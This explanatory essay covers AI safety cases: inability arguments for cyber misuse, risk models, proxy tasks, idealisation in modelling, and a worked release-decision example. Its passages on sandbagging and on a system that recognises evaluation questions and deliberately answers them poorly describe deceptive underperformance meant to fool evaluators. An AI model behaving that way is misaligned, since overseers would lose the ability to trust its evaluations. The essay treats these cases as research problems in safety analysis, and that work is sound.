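# AI safety cases: how detailed their models must be, and whether costlier errors demand stronger evidence

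## What a safety case argues and what it has to model

An AI safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A developer typically writes one before a major decision, such as whether to release a new system. Reviewers inside or outside the company look for flaws in it, and then someone with authority, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether to go ahead.

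Safety cases were in use long before they were applied to AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had long shown that a design was safe by showing that it followed set rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems comprehensively, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives this history and proposes the method for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

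### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence supports them. Evidence can be test results, expert judgement, mathematical proof or records of how the company works.

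The scope of a safety case specifies which version of the system the argument covers, with which safeguards, who can use it and for how long. The sketch covers a system available to anyone with a free online account. It allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and supporting software that people use with the system. Once actual improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

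Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer's argument has to convince them otherwise. Test results alone are not enough, because a developer who has run fifty tests and found no danger must still explain why those tests would have found it if it existed.

### The inability argument, step by step

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a capable AI system will do no harm into four families. It illustrates them with possible reasons to believe a diamond is safe from a robber: he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument holds that the AI system cannot do what serious harm would require, even if someone removed every safeguard.

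In 2024 developers largely relied on arguments of this kind, often without writing them out. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote one out for cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It is an early template for developers to fill in, and it reports no tests of a real system. The argument goes from a general objective to a test score, then from the score back to the objective.

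The template's top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues keep this claim qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI. They leave it to others to weigh the benefits and decide what risk is acceptable. Below the top claim, they separate conventional attacks, which people understand from experience, from novel ones, which resemble nothing yet seen. Testing covers only conventional attacks, because a developer cannot list and test for attacks of an unknown kind. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

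The next part is the risk model, which describes how harm could come about. In the template it consists of an actor, a means of harm and a target. The actor in the worked example is a person with some technical background but little or no knowledge of security, who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. An appendix gives this person a budget of up to $1,000, several weeks to spend and access to commercial AI models. The danger is "uplift", which Goemans and colleagues define as a jump in effectiveness to a higher tier in a ranking of seven actors. The tier just above the person in the example is the "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience. The template leaves out how likely the harm is and how much damage it would do, both of which a fuller risk model would include.

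Developers need not evaluate every tier. Goemans and colleagues want them to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, because they reason that a system that cannot enable the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive. A tool might not move anyone to a higher tier but still let people already on a tier attack far more often. Goemans and colleagues themselves call for a notion of uplift that includes scale and frequency.

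Testing an AI system on a real power grid would be irresponsible, so testers use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles that a computer can grade and in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string from a practice system. A threshold score marks the level of an apprentice. Setting it requires finding out how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search to help them, ideally by experiment and otherwise by asking experts.

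In a capability evaluation, the AI system may attempt the exercises alone or with hints from a person, or volunteers may attempt them with its help through a chat window. The choice can change the result, since an attacker with some skill might build an automated agent around the AI system and achieve more with it than by chatting. In any set-up, a low score is informative only if the testers have tried hard to get a high one, an effort called elicitation. The most demanding elicitation involves repeated rounds of better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task done well), until more work brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues let the required effort depend on the attacker in the risk model, with less needed for an unskilled attacker than for a state. Even after thorough elicitation, the score may be too low if the AI system deliberately underperforms,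 which is known as sandbagging.

If the system scores below the apprentice line, the developer argues that it cannot do the exercises and so cannot lift a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. After repeating the procedure for the other risk models, the developer concludes that conventional attacks with the system's help pose no unacceptable risk. Each step can fail, and Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to the steps, which are reasons that would undermine a claim or an inference if they were true. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks at which the system does badly.

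### Where the models come in

In this field, "model" can mean the AI model, which is the trained program under test, or the risk model, which is a human-written description of how that program might contribute to harm. Testers can measure the AI model perfectly and still reach a false conclusion if the risk model is wrong about who will use the program.

Nor is the risk model the only simplified picture on which the argument depends. Each step has its own.

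| Step | Simplified picture | How reality may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A person with fixed skill, money and time, and a class of target | Attackers may have more patience, more money or accomplices |
| Proxy task | An exercise in place of a real target | Real targets may be harder or easier than the exercise |
| Threshold score | Study volunteers, or experts' estimates, in place of attackers | Volunteers lack an attacker's motives and constraints |
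| Evaluation set-up | One way for a person and an AI system to work together | Users may find a more effective way |
| Elicitation | The AI system with the testers' own prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Other people may have better tools, or private data to train it on |

A safety case contains models of the AI system, the person using it and the world through which harm would pass. It also has to draw a system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings. An inability argument leaves the developer's safeguards outside that boundary but has to include any tools and extra training a user could plausibly add, because the claim is about what an attacker could do with the system.

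The hardest thing to show is that these pictures contain enough. Wherever Goemans and colleagues break a claim into parts, they add a side claim that the parts are complete. They leave two of these side claims as assumptions without evidence: that the choice of tasks and the threshold scores are all that matters about the proxy tasks, and that poor effort and sandbagging are the only key sources of under-elicitation. Their list of open problems includes the question "How many evaluation setups are enough?", and they regard this sort of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

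### What followed the template

Later work addressed weaknesses in the inability argument and then began to turn to other arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gave a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments about cyber misuse. One is that "uplift" may have a stricter meaning in the upper claims than in the claims meant to support them, so the argument proves less than it seems to. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketched an argument that safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a threshold. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addressed alignment, meaning whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend.

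The terms for these arguments have changed over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "intrinsic" arguments to cover both a system that cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and a system whose training makes it refuse harmful requests. Refusal is better classed separately, as a safeguard, because a system that refuses may still be able to cause serious harm, and Buhl and colleagues note that users have found refusals easy to get around.

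Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to need other arguments, because improving systems eventually cross the capability thresholds. This has begun to happen. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Systems with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes, also need safeguards during development. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer with such evidence cannot rely on an inability argument. These arguments can also be inadequate for weaker systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable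 Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks a case that relied on inability arguments from Google DeepMind, concludes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own.

Companies have started to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, with full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines don't cover deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. But in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK's AI Security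 Institute that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case.

The inability argument remains the best place to study the modelling, because the arguments that succeed it also depend on deciding what the adversary is like. A control argument, for example, has to show that neither users nor AI systems can get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues structure that demonstration like an inability argument, by working out what strategies an adversary might try, finding tasks that stand in for them, and testing.

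### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI system and must decide whether to release it to the public. The developer worries that unskilled people could use it to carry out damaging cyber attacks. Its evaluations, of the kind Goemans and colleagues describe, are incomplete, as such evidence always is.

If the developer judges the system safe and it is in fact dangerous, that is a false negative. Release goes ahead, and attacks follow that would not otherwise have happened. If the developer judges the system dangerous and it is in fact safe, that is a false positive. The public goes without a useful tool, and so do the people who would have used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. (The terms work as they do in medicine, where a "positive" test is one that finds the disease.)

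Testing by itself is prone to false negatives. A single demonstration can establish that a system has a capability, but its absence is harder to establish because, as Clymer and colleagues explain, a system may not reveal all it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A developer can compensate with a margin of safety, for instance by requiring that the system fail at much easier versions of the dangerous task. But if the margin is wide enough, hardly any useful system will pass, and many of those held back will be harmless.

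How far to take the modelling presumably depends on how serious each mistake would be, and the early literature hints at this. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to set lower maximum probabilities for worse catastrophes. Goemans and colleagues remark that the right type of evidence depends partly on "the criticality of certainty", but do not develop the point. Neither paper specifies how detailed a picture of the system, its users and their targets the safety case needs. That leaves open how much the model must contain before anyone should act on it, and whether that amount, or the strength of the evidence a decision-maker should demand, depends on how serious an error would be.

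## Kinds of simplification in models of dangerous capabilities

How much detail a risk model needs depends partly on whether its makers simplify by leaving things out or by assuming something false. A model that omits the attacker's age is incomplete but contains nothing false, whereas a model in which every attacker gives up after a week contains a false assumption. A developer who relies on the second model has not accounted for attackers who persist longer.

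### Omission, distortion and inexactness

Abstraction means leaving a factor out without saying anything false. Galileo's law of falling bodies has no term for a body's colour. AI evaluators seldom mention the chips a system runs on. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, leave the chips out of their account because claims about what a system can do rarely depend on them.

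Idealisation means knowingly representing something as other than it is. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, defines idealisations as assumptions that scientists make without regard for whether they are true, often knowing they are false. Biologists, for example, often treat a population as infinite, which lets them ignore genetic drift (chance changes in how common a trait is). An AI evaluator idealises by assuming that an attacker's skill stays constant over several weeks of working with the system, although a real person would learn.

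Gregory Morgan, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, a review of Potochnik's book of that name, distinguishes abstraction, which leaves features out, from idealisation, which gives the target a property that it lacks. The distinction is less clear in practice. A risk model may omit accomplices, but anyone who uses it to calculate the chance of an attack has in effect assumed that the attacker has none.

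*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) proposes using "approximation" for an inexact description of the real system, and "idealization" for a second system, real or imagined, whose properties describe the first one inexactly. "The pressure in this tyre is about two atmospheres" is an approximation, whereas a gas of point particles that never interact is an idealization. In AI evaluation, a measured success rate is an approximation. If a system solves 20 of 50 exercises, its true rate on exercises of that type could, on standard statistical assumptions, lie anywhere from roughly 27% to 54%. More runs would narrow that range, but they would not make an idealization, such as the imagined attacker, more realistic.

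A conservative assumption is an idealisation chosen so that any error overstates the danger. An engineer might test a bridge design by assuming that the heaviest lorries fill every lane at once. An AI evaluator might count a system as able to do a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts, assuming that it always performs at its best. Developers sometimes use such assumptions in place of detail, which works only if any error does overstate the danger.

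### What would justify keeping an idealisation

When Michael Weisberg published *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), scholars agreed that idealisation was important but not on what it was or what justified it. Sullivan (2024) explains in *SIDEs* that Weisberg sorted idealisations by what scientists do, which norms they follow and how they justify those norms. His three kinds are Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealisation, and each would give a developer a different kind of permission to simplify a model.

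Galilean idealisation distorts a model to make a problem manageable, with the intention of removing the distortion later. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, whose account *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarises, accepts such distortions as long as scientists can replace them, at least in principle, as science progresses. Sullivan describes a case that fits this pattern, though she does not call it Galilean idealisation. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution and understated that of motorways, and the modellers later removed the distortion.

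In a safety case, a Galilean idealisation would support at most a provisional conclusion. A developer might test a system through a chat window because its automated agent is not ready, and promise to repeat the tests later. That promise adds nothing to the present argument and may be hard to keep. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that idealisations are not easily reversed. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, respond with examples from physics to argue that scientists can check an idealisation without fully reversing it, by relating it to something more realistic under looser standards of closeness. Applied to AI, this would let a developer repeat a few tests with a rough agent before the full one is ready, to see whether the chat-only result was badly wrong.

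Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the outcome. Michael Strevens, its best-known defender, holds that scientists may distort the other factors, and that doing so marks them as irrelevant. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature on the false assumption that its particles never interact. Physicists can put the interactions back by adding terms to the equation, each from a more accurate picture of the gas. Sullivan explains that these terms are vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature. The false assumption therefore correctly indicates that interactions hardly matter in those conditions.

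The blog post *Idealisations in Economics* also warns against judging the size of an idealisation by counting what it removes, since ignoring the collisions in a gas removes an enormous number of them. It adds that a factor can be irrelevant to one question but essential to another. Collisions do not affect the product of a gas's pressure and volume, but they do affect how fast the gas spreads from an open container.

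Under this view, a developer would have the firmest permission of the three to simplify, but would also have to do the most work. The developer could fix a factor at a false value only after showing that changing the value would not change the verdict, for example by repeating the evaluation with different values. This permission would cover one claim at a time. For example, the number of people using an AI system may not affect whether it can lift any one of them to the level of an apprentice, but it certainly affects how many attacks follow.

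Checking factors one by one assumes that the contributions of relevant and irrelevant features can be separated. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* challenges this assumption, which is common to many accounts of idealisation. The assumption may fail in AI evaluation. For example, extra time may make no difference to a system that cannot run code but greatly improve one that can. An evaluator who tested only the first system, varying only the time, would wrongly mark time as irrelevant.

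In what Weisberg calls multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several models with different and sometimes incompatible assumptions because no single model serves every aim. Gregory Morgan mentions sets of climate models that might be useful for prediction but not for understanding how the climate changes. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that the category misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way scientists use several models together. Under this category, a developer could write one risk model for a lone amateur and another for a state. But the category gives no rule for choosing between the models when they support different decisions, and a safety case has to end in one decision. Averaging the results would let a low risk estimate offset a high one, so a cautious developer would act on the worse result unless there were specific reasons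 to distrust it.

Potochnik rejects the expectation that idealisations are temporary. People with limited minds need simple patterns to understand a causally complex world, and false assumptions help them see those patterns. Some idealisations therefore have "permanent scientific value", in the phrase Morgan quotes. Potochnik accepts an assumption when its divergence from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the model and the model's purpose. Unlike Strevens, she allows scientists to idealise factors that make a difference. For example, a biologist studying the role of natural selection may assume an infinite population even if drift influenced the outcome, as long as drift did not swamp selection.

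Critics think she gives up too much. Morgan replies that a trait either is or is not an adaptation, and that a model that treats a side effect as an adaptation would mislead. In *Models, representation, and idealization*, Zamora Bonilla argues that scientists who accept falsehoods may still be after truth, just as a research team that buys a cheaper, less exact calculator still cares about exactness.

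Despite their dispute, Potochnik and Strevens would ask for nearly the same thing from a safety case's model. Potochnik allows a model to distort a real influence when the aim is to understand some other influence. When the aim is to represent every important influence on a trait, she says, a model may assume an infinite population only if genetic drift is in fact unimportant. A safety case has this second kind of aim, because the developer wants to know whether all the important factors together could produce serious harm. On Potochnik's view, developers can also permanently keep a simplification that meets this standard, such as sorting attackers into seven tiers, without apologising for it.

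### What a capability belongs to

Before simplifying a capability, a developer has to specify which system has it. A language model (a program trained on text) is at its core a mathematical function that takes a list of text fragments and scores each possible next fragment. To make it usable, engineers must add a procedure that turns typed text into fragments and another that picks fragments based on the scores. Companies often also add hidden instructions, content filters and connections to other software.

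Harding and Sharadin identify the AI model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, and it suits evaluators, who vary the surrounding parts from test to test. They count a part as belonging to the AI model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations. When the surrounding software becomes very complex, for example by chaining many calls to the language model, they think it appropriate to speak of a new model.

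Harding and Sharadin distinguish what an AI model can do from what a person can do by using it, and they leave the second question to another paper. An AI model might be unable to create malicious software but still enable inexperienced programmers to create it. A safety case about misuse must cover such cases, because uplift concerns what a person can do with the model's help.

For the AI model itself, Harding and Sharadin adapt the old philosophical idea that someone can do something if they would do it if they tried. Evaluators first decide which questions test the capability and what counts as success. An AI model then has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across those questions when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. They call producing such directed output "trying" for convenience, without committing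 themselves to the view that AI models have intentions.

Each part of the definition guards against a different error. The reliability requirement excludes luck, since a program that prints random text will occasionally print a correct answer. The definition allows for different background conditions because a bad prompt can make a capable AI model fail. The clause about trying excludes coincidence. If a user tells an AI model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be right even though the model hasn't added the numbers.

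Evaluators can test whether an output was an attempt at the task by varying the question. The output should change when they alter something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24 in an addition problem, but stay the same when they alter something irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of "+". They discard the outputs that fail this test and score the rest. They repeat this under several sets of background conditions, and reliable success under any one set is enough to conclude that the model has the capability.

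An AI model might be able to write a working attack program but fail the exercise because it has no means of running code. On this analysis it still has the capability, because tools are background conditions and it would succeed under some set of them. This is the right result for an inability argument, since an attacker could supply the tool. But "some set of background conditions" is a very broad standard, since almost any AI model would succeed if given a tool that carried out the whole attack at a single command. Harding and Sharadin can exclude some rigged conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, by arguing that an AI model that merely repeats the answer is not attempting the task. That argument is less convincing for a very powerful tool, because a model that issues the command may well be attempting the attack. The developer still has to determine which tools an attacker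 could plausibly obtain, because this cannot be worked out from the definition.

Harding and Sharadin also recognise a narrower, deployment-specific ability, which evaluators assess by holding fixed whatever users cannot change. If a company ran an AI model behind a perfect content filter, the model would keep its general ability to produce harmful text but lack the ability in that deployment. They compare this to a person who keeps the general ability to break a vase even when it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. An inability argument requires that the model lack the general ability, while for an argument from safeguards it is enough that the model lacks the narrower one.

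Sandbagging is a harder case because it is hard to recognise. In principle, outputs directed at failing are not attempts under this analysis, so evaluators should discard them rather than count them as evidence of inability. But suppose an AI model works out every sum correctly and then adds one. It answers 58 when asked for 23 + 34, 59 when 24 replaces 23, and 58 again when "plus" replaces the sign. It passes both parts of the test for trying to add, so the evaluators record a sincere failure.

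An evaluator might notice that "adds one to the correct sum" predicts the outputs better than "tries to add and fails". This would be much harder to notice if the errors were irregular. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot settle which explanation is best, and suggest that evaluators may need to examine the computation inside the AI model. They also warn against firm claims about an ability when the AI model attempts the task on only a narrow range of questions.

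The analysis also has a known counterexample. Developers often train AI models on people's preferences between answers, which makes harmful answers rarer. Harding and Sharadin think this usually changes how often a model tries to do harmful things but leaves its ability intact, which supports classing refusal as a safeguard. But if such training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could bring about an attempt, most people would say that the ability had gone, even though the conditional might still be true. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. The unrepaired version is safer for a safety case because it errs towards finding a capability and because, they report, even innocent further training easily undoes this kind of tuning.

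### Five recurring simplifications

Five simplifications come up again and again when developers move from a capability to a claim about danger.

| Simplification | Omission or distortion | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| One typical attacker | Distortion | Usually understates the danger |
| Independent attempts | Distortion | Understates it when evaluators interpret failures; can overstate it when they forecast attacks |
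| A fixed system | Omission, which becomes a distortion if the case is applied to later versions | Usually understates the danger |
| A proxy equal to the real task | Distortion | Either |
| No rival sources of help | Omission | Overstates the system's own contribution; can understate what it adds in combination |

Modelling only a typical attacker can understate the risk, because most of the harm may come from unusual attackers. If 99 of 100 attackers have no chance of success and the last has a 50% chance, the typical attacker is harmless, but there is still a 50% chance that someone succeeds. The model overstates the risk only if the developer picks an attacker much more capable than most real ones, which is a conservative assumption.

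Independence means the result of one attempt does not affect the chance of success in another. If a system fails 100 independent attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. But if all 100 failed for the same reason, perhaps a badly worded prompt, they provide little more evidence than a single failure, and the success rate with a better prompt could be high. Assuming independence in this case makes the system look safer than the evidence warrants.

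Forecasts can overstate risk by treating repeated attempts as independent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the 1% may be an average over targets, where attacks always succeed against one target in a hundred and never against the rest. An attacker who keeps trying the same target then has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they make. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, which raises the overall chance again.

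Treating the system as fixed leaves out the better prompts, tools and training that people will find after the tests. An allowance for improvement, like the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, corrects for some of this. Strictly speaking, Harding and Sharadin count an AI model with further training as a new model, but they treat a capability that emerges after a little training as indirect evidence that the original already had it. Changes can also make a system safer, though added safeguards do not help show that it lacks a dangerous capability.

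A proxy task can overstate or understate a model's capability, and the developer can't assume which. Harding and Sharadin call the difference between what a test measures and what matters in use an "operationalisation gap". They cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another. BERT owed much of its score to three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. On examples where those rules gave the wrong answer, its performance fell. A proxy of this kind overstates capability. A security exercise can understate it, because the exercise sets one target while a real attacker can choose the weakest of many.

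An attacker without the new system can still turn to search engines, accomplices or other AI systems. If the comparison group in an uplift study has fewer of these than a real attacker would, the measured uplift will include help that was available anyway. Goemans and colleagues would set their thresholds with people who have only internet search, which risks this error now that capable AI systems are widely available. Leaving these other sources out of the model altogether can also hide a danger, because an attacker might use the new system for the one step that no other source can help with.

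### The look-up table

A look-up table could store an expert-quality answer to every question in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities and return nothing for any other input. It would get full marks, and evaluators who saw only questions and answers could not tell it apart from a system with an expert's knowledge. The score is evidence of serious danger if they assume that whatever produced the answers will also work on new questions, but if they assume that the answers were stored, it shows only that the system can pass this evaluation.

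New questions would expose this table, but not a longer one that also covered them. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers needs only 8,100 entries, but a table of every possible input 20 fragments long, from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about 10<sup>94</sup>, far more than anyone could store. Evaluators can therefore rule out a table that covers everything, but not stored answers to the questions in a well-known test. Harding and Sharadin report a real case in which researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of problems about cause and effect. Even a table could be dangerous if attackers happened to ask exactly the questions it covers.

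A low score is open to the same doubt. A system could recognise the evaluation's questions, answer them from a stored list of poor answers, and use its full ability on everything else. Its results would be identical to those of a system that lacks the ability. Further questions from the same evaluators might not help, because the system might recognise those too. To read the low score as inability, the developer has to assume that the system works the same way inside and outside the test. Support for that assumption has to come from something other than the score, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the system or an examination of its internal workings.

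## How to decide whether a factor belongs in the model

No risk model can include everything that might affect the danger, and trying to include it all would make the model useless. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins imagined a faithful model of interacting species. It would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Computers could not have solved the equations, and no reader could have understood the solution. A developer writing a safety case therefore needs a rule for leaving factors out, and the most promising rule starts from the model's purpose.

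### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science call this approach the adequacy-for-purpose view. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should ultimately ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than how closely it resembles its target. Modellers usually already know that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little point in testing whether the whole model is true. Such a test can also mislead, because people who see a model match some observations may trust its other results, even where the false assumptions matter more.

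Parker calls a model adequate in a weaker sense if using it on a single occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a stronger sense if using it would very likely achieve the purpose across a type of occasion, with a given kind of user, method and circumstances. In her example, forecasters use a model to predict whether a storm will push the sea above hazardous levels within 48 hours. One correct forecast makes the model adequate on that occasion, even if it usually fails. A safety case needs the stronger sense, because a developer who releases a system after a careless analysis and sees no attacks may just have been lucky. Reviewers who decide before release can only judge whether this way of reasoning is reliable.

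A model's adequacy depends on both how closely it resembles its target and whether it suits its users, their method, their circumstances and their goal. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to people who cannot understand them. A risk model with forty inputs might be more accurate than one with four, but a board of directors that cannot understand it will not find its mistakes.

Judging whether a model is adequate is harder than judging whether it is accurate. An evaluator can check accuracy one feature at a time, but a large error in one part of a model may do no harm if another part reliably cancels it. There are usually several ways to build an adequate model, so it is often unclear how closely an intermediate result should match observations. A model that works in one setting may also fail in a slightly different one. Errors that cancel are especially risky in a safety case. For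 example, a model that overestimates the number of attackers and underestimates their skill might give the right answer for this year's system but the wrong one for a later system that helps skilled attackers more.

One objection to Parker's view is that it blames an excellent model for the failings of its users or their methods. She replies that she is calling the model inadequate only in that setting, and that the best remedy may be to change the method. Another objection is that some science aims simply at accurate description. She replies that accurate description can itself be the purpose. A third is that she makes accuracy look unimportant. She agrees that highly accurate models serve many purposes well, but expects that human limitations will sometimes make simpler ones more suitable, perhaps permanently.

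The remaining objection, which matters most for safety cases, is that evaluators have so much to consider at once that they may often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate. The philosopher Joel Katzav took this view of climate models and proposed asking only whether their results are real possibilities, roughly outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that this is still adequacy for a purpose, just an easier one, and recommends looking for easier purposes when the original is out of reach. A developer can follow this advice up to a point by asking only whether the number of attacks will stay below a limit, rather than predicting the number itself. But showing that it might stay below the limit is not enough to justify release.

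### The decision-reversal test

Parker leaves open whether there could be a general theory of which features make a model adequate for which purposes. A safety case has a narrow enough purpose to suggest a rule, though she does not state it. The model supports a choice, usually between releasing a system and holding it back. The developer must therefore include a factor, or bound its effect, if some plausible value of it would reverse that choice. Other factors can be left out, even if they have some effect.

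One of Parker's examples comes close to applying this rule. Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) built a fast model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta. They checked whether the model correctly placed past water levels in key lakes above or below the levels at which significant damage begins. For that check, a small error near one of those damage levels matters more than a large error far from any of them.

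Levins gives an example of bounding a factor. Early geneticists wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change, and they treated its strength as constant although they knew that environments vary. Levins points out that selection varying between 0.001 and 0.01 has effects between those of constant selection at the two values. If the answer is the same at both ends, the variation cannot change it. In a later paper, *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins adds that the variation became essential once geneticists asked whether a changing environment could reduce genetic variety. Likewise, a developer who reuses a risk model for a new decision has to apply the test again.

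Starting from the decision can also shorten the list of factors. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, 2025) recommends identifying the decision before designing any tests. In its running example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and is concerned only with the coming year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluators can ignore attacks on them. The official is worried about software developers who already work at the targeted infrastructure, so skill at scouting a target from outside is not critical.

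Which factors matter also depends on which way the decision leans. If the model supports release, only a factor that adds danger can reverse the decision, so the developer can ignore the chance that police will catch some attackers early. If the model supports holding back, that chance might matter. The test does not specify how unlikely a value must be before it stops being plausible. Parker notes in a footnote that more careful assessment is desirable when a mistake about adequacy could have serious consequences, so value judgements enter into the choice of model.

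### A worked release decision

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer will release a system only if it would cause no more than 0.5 extra successful attacks a year, or one every two years. The risk model assumes that 1,000 people attempt an attack each year, once each. Without the system, 0.10% of them succeed, and with it 0.14% do. The expected number of extra successful attacks is

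1,000 × (0.0014 − 0.0010) = 0.4 a year.

This is below the limit, so the model favours release.

Suppose the model omits a factor, such as help from accomplices, that would raise the number of extra attacks by 10%. Including it raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.44, which is still below the limit of 0.5, so the developer can leave it out. But three such factors together raise the estimate to 0.4 × 1.1³, or about 0.53, so omitting all three leads to the wrong decision. The developer therefore has to apply the test to all the omitted factors together. Here they can raise the result by at most 25% before the decision changes, and two 10% factors already raise it by 21%.

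The assumption that everyone tries only once is a much bigger problem. If each person makes three independent tries, about 0.30% succeed at least once without the system and 0.42% with it, which gives about 1.2 extra successes.

| Version of the model | Extra successful attacks a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | Release |
| One omitted factor worth 10% | 0.44 | Release |
| Two such factors | 0.48 | Release |
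| Three such factors | 0.53 | Hold back |
| Three independent tries per person | 1.20 | Hold back |

An average of just over 1.25 independent tries per person is enough to exceed the limit. People who fail will very plausibly try again, so the model has to include retries. It also has to represent how independent one person's tries are, because the figure stays at 0.4 if anyone who fails once would fail every time.

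### Varying the inputs and the models

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. A useful version finds how far each input must move for the result to reach the limit. In the example, the number of attackers would have to rise by 25%, to 1,250. The success rate would only have to rise from 0.14% to 0.15% with the system, or fall from 0.10% to 0.09% without it. The result depends on the difference between these two small rates, so a small error in either causes a large error in the result. Estimating a rate of 0.14% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take more than 500,000 observed attempts. A real developer would need a wider margin or another way to establish the rates.

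Changing one input at a time misses combinations. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a standard remedy, Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities and runs the model thousands of times on random draws. Suppose each of the three omitted factors could add anything from nothing to 10%, with all values equally likely. If the factors are independent, the total exceeds the limit in about 5% of runs. If they rise and fall together, perhaps because the best-funded attackers also have the most accomplices and the most patience, the total exceeds the limit in about 23% of runs, even though the worst case is the same. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

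A developer can also vary the model itself. Levins proposed treating a problem with several models, each simplified differently, and calling a result robust if they all lead to it. He used three models to support the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. One had two distinct environments, another had a continuous range of them, and the third added simple genetics. His example of a fragile result came from a standard equation for population growth, which implied that species that multiply quickly have smaller average populations. Adding a single term for predators could reverse that result. A safety case built on a fragile result could fail because of one missing factor.

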